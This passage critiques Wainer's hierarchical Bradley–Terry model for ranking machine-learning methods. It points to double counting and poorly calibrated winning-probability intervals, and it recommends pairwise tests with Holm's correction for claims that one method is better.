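These figures leave out the prior. Including it would lower them somewhat, but the shrinkage cannot correct for a standard deviation that is wrong by a factor of 2.4.

In Wainer's own experiments, the probabilities that one method was better than another were higher when all 16 methods were in the pool than when the same three methods were compared alone. Wainer calls this surprising, since corrections for multiple comparisons make findings rarer as the pool grows, but double counting would explain it.

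Wainer also tested the predictions on new data sets, where the model's 90 percent intervals for the winning probability contained the observed share of wins only 32 to 44 percent of the time. This test exaggerates how poor the intervals are, because the observed share came from only ten new data sets and would often fall outside even a correct interval. Wainer found that the average predictions were about right, so the model's estimates of how often a method wins are more trustworthy than its intervals around them.

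These problems do not refute the general argument about hierarchical models. A model that treated each data set's ranking as one observation could avoid the double counting, and a model with a separate probability for each pair, like the more reliable models of Wurth and colleagues, could represent cycles. Until someone checks such a model on methods known to be equal, a pairwise test with Holm's correction is the safer basis for claiming that one method is better than another, and the Bradley–Terry winning probabilities are best used to describe the size of the lead.
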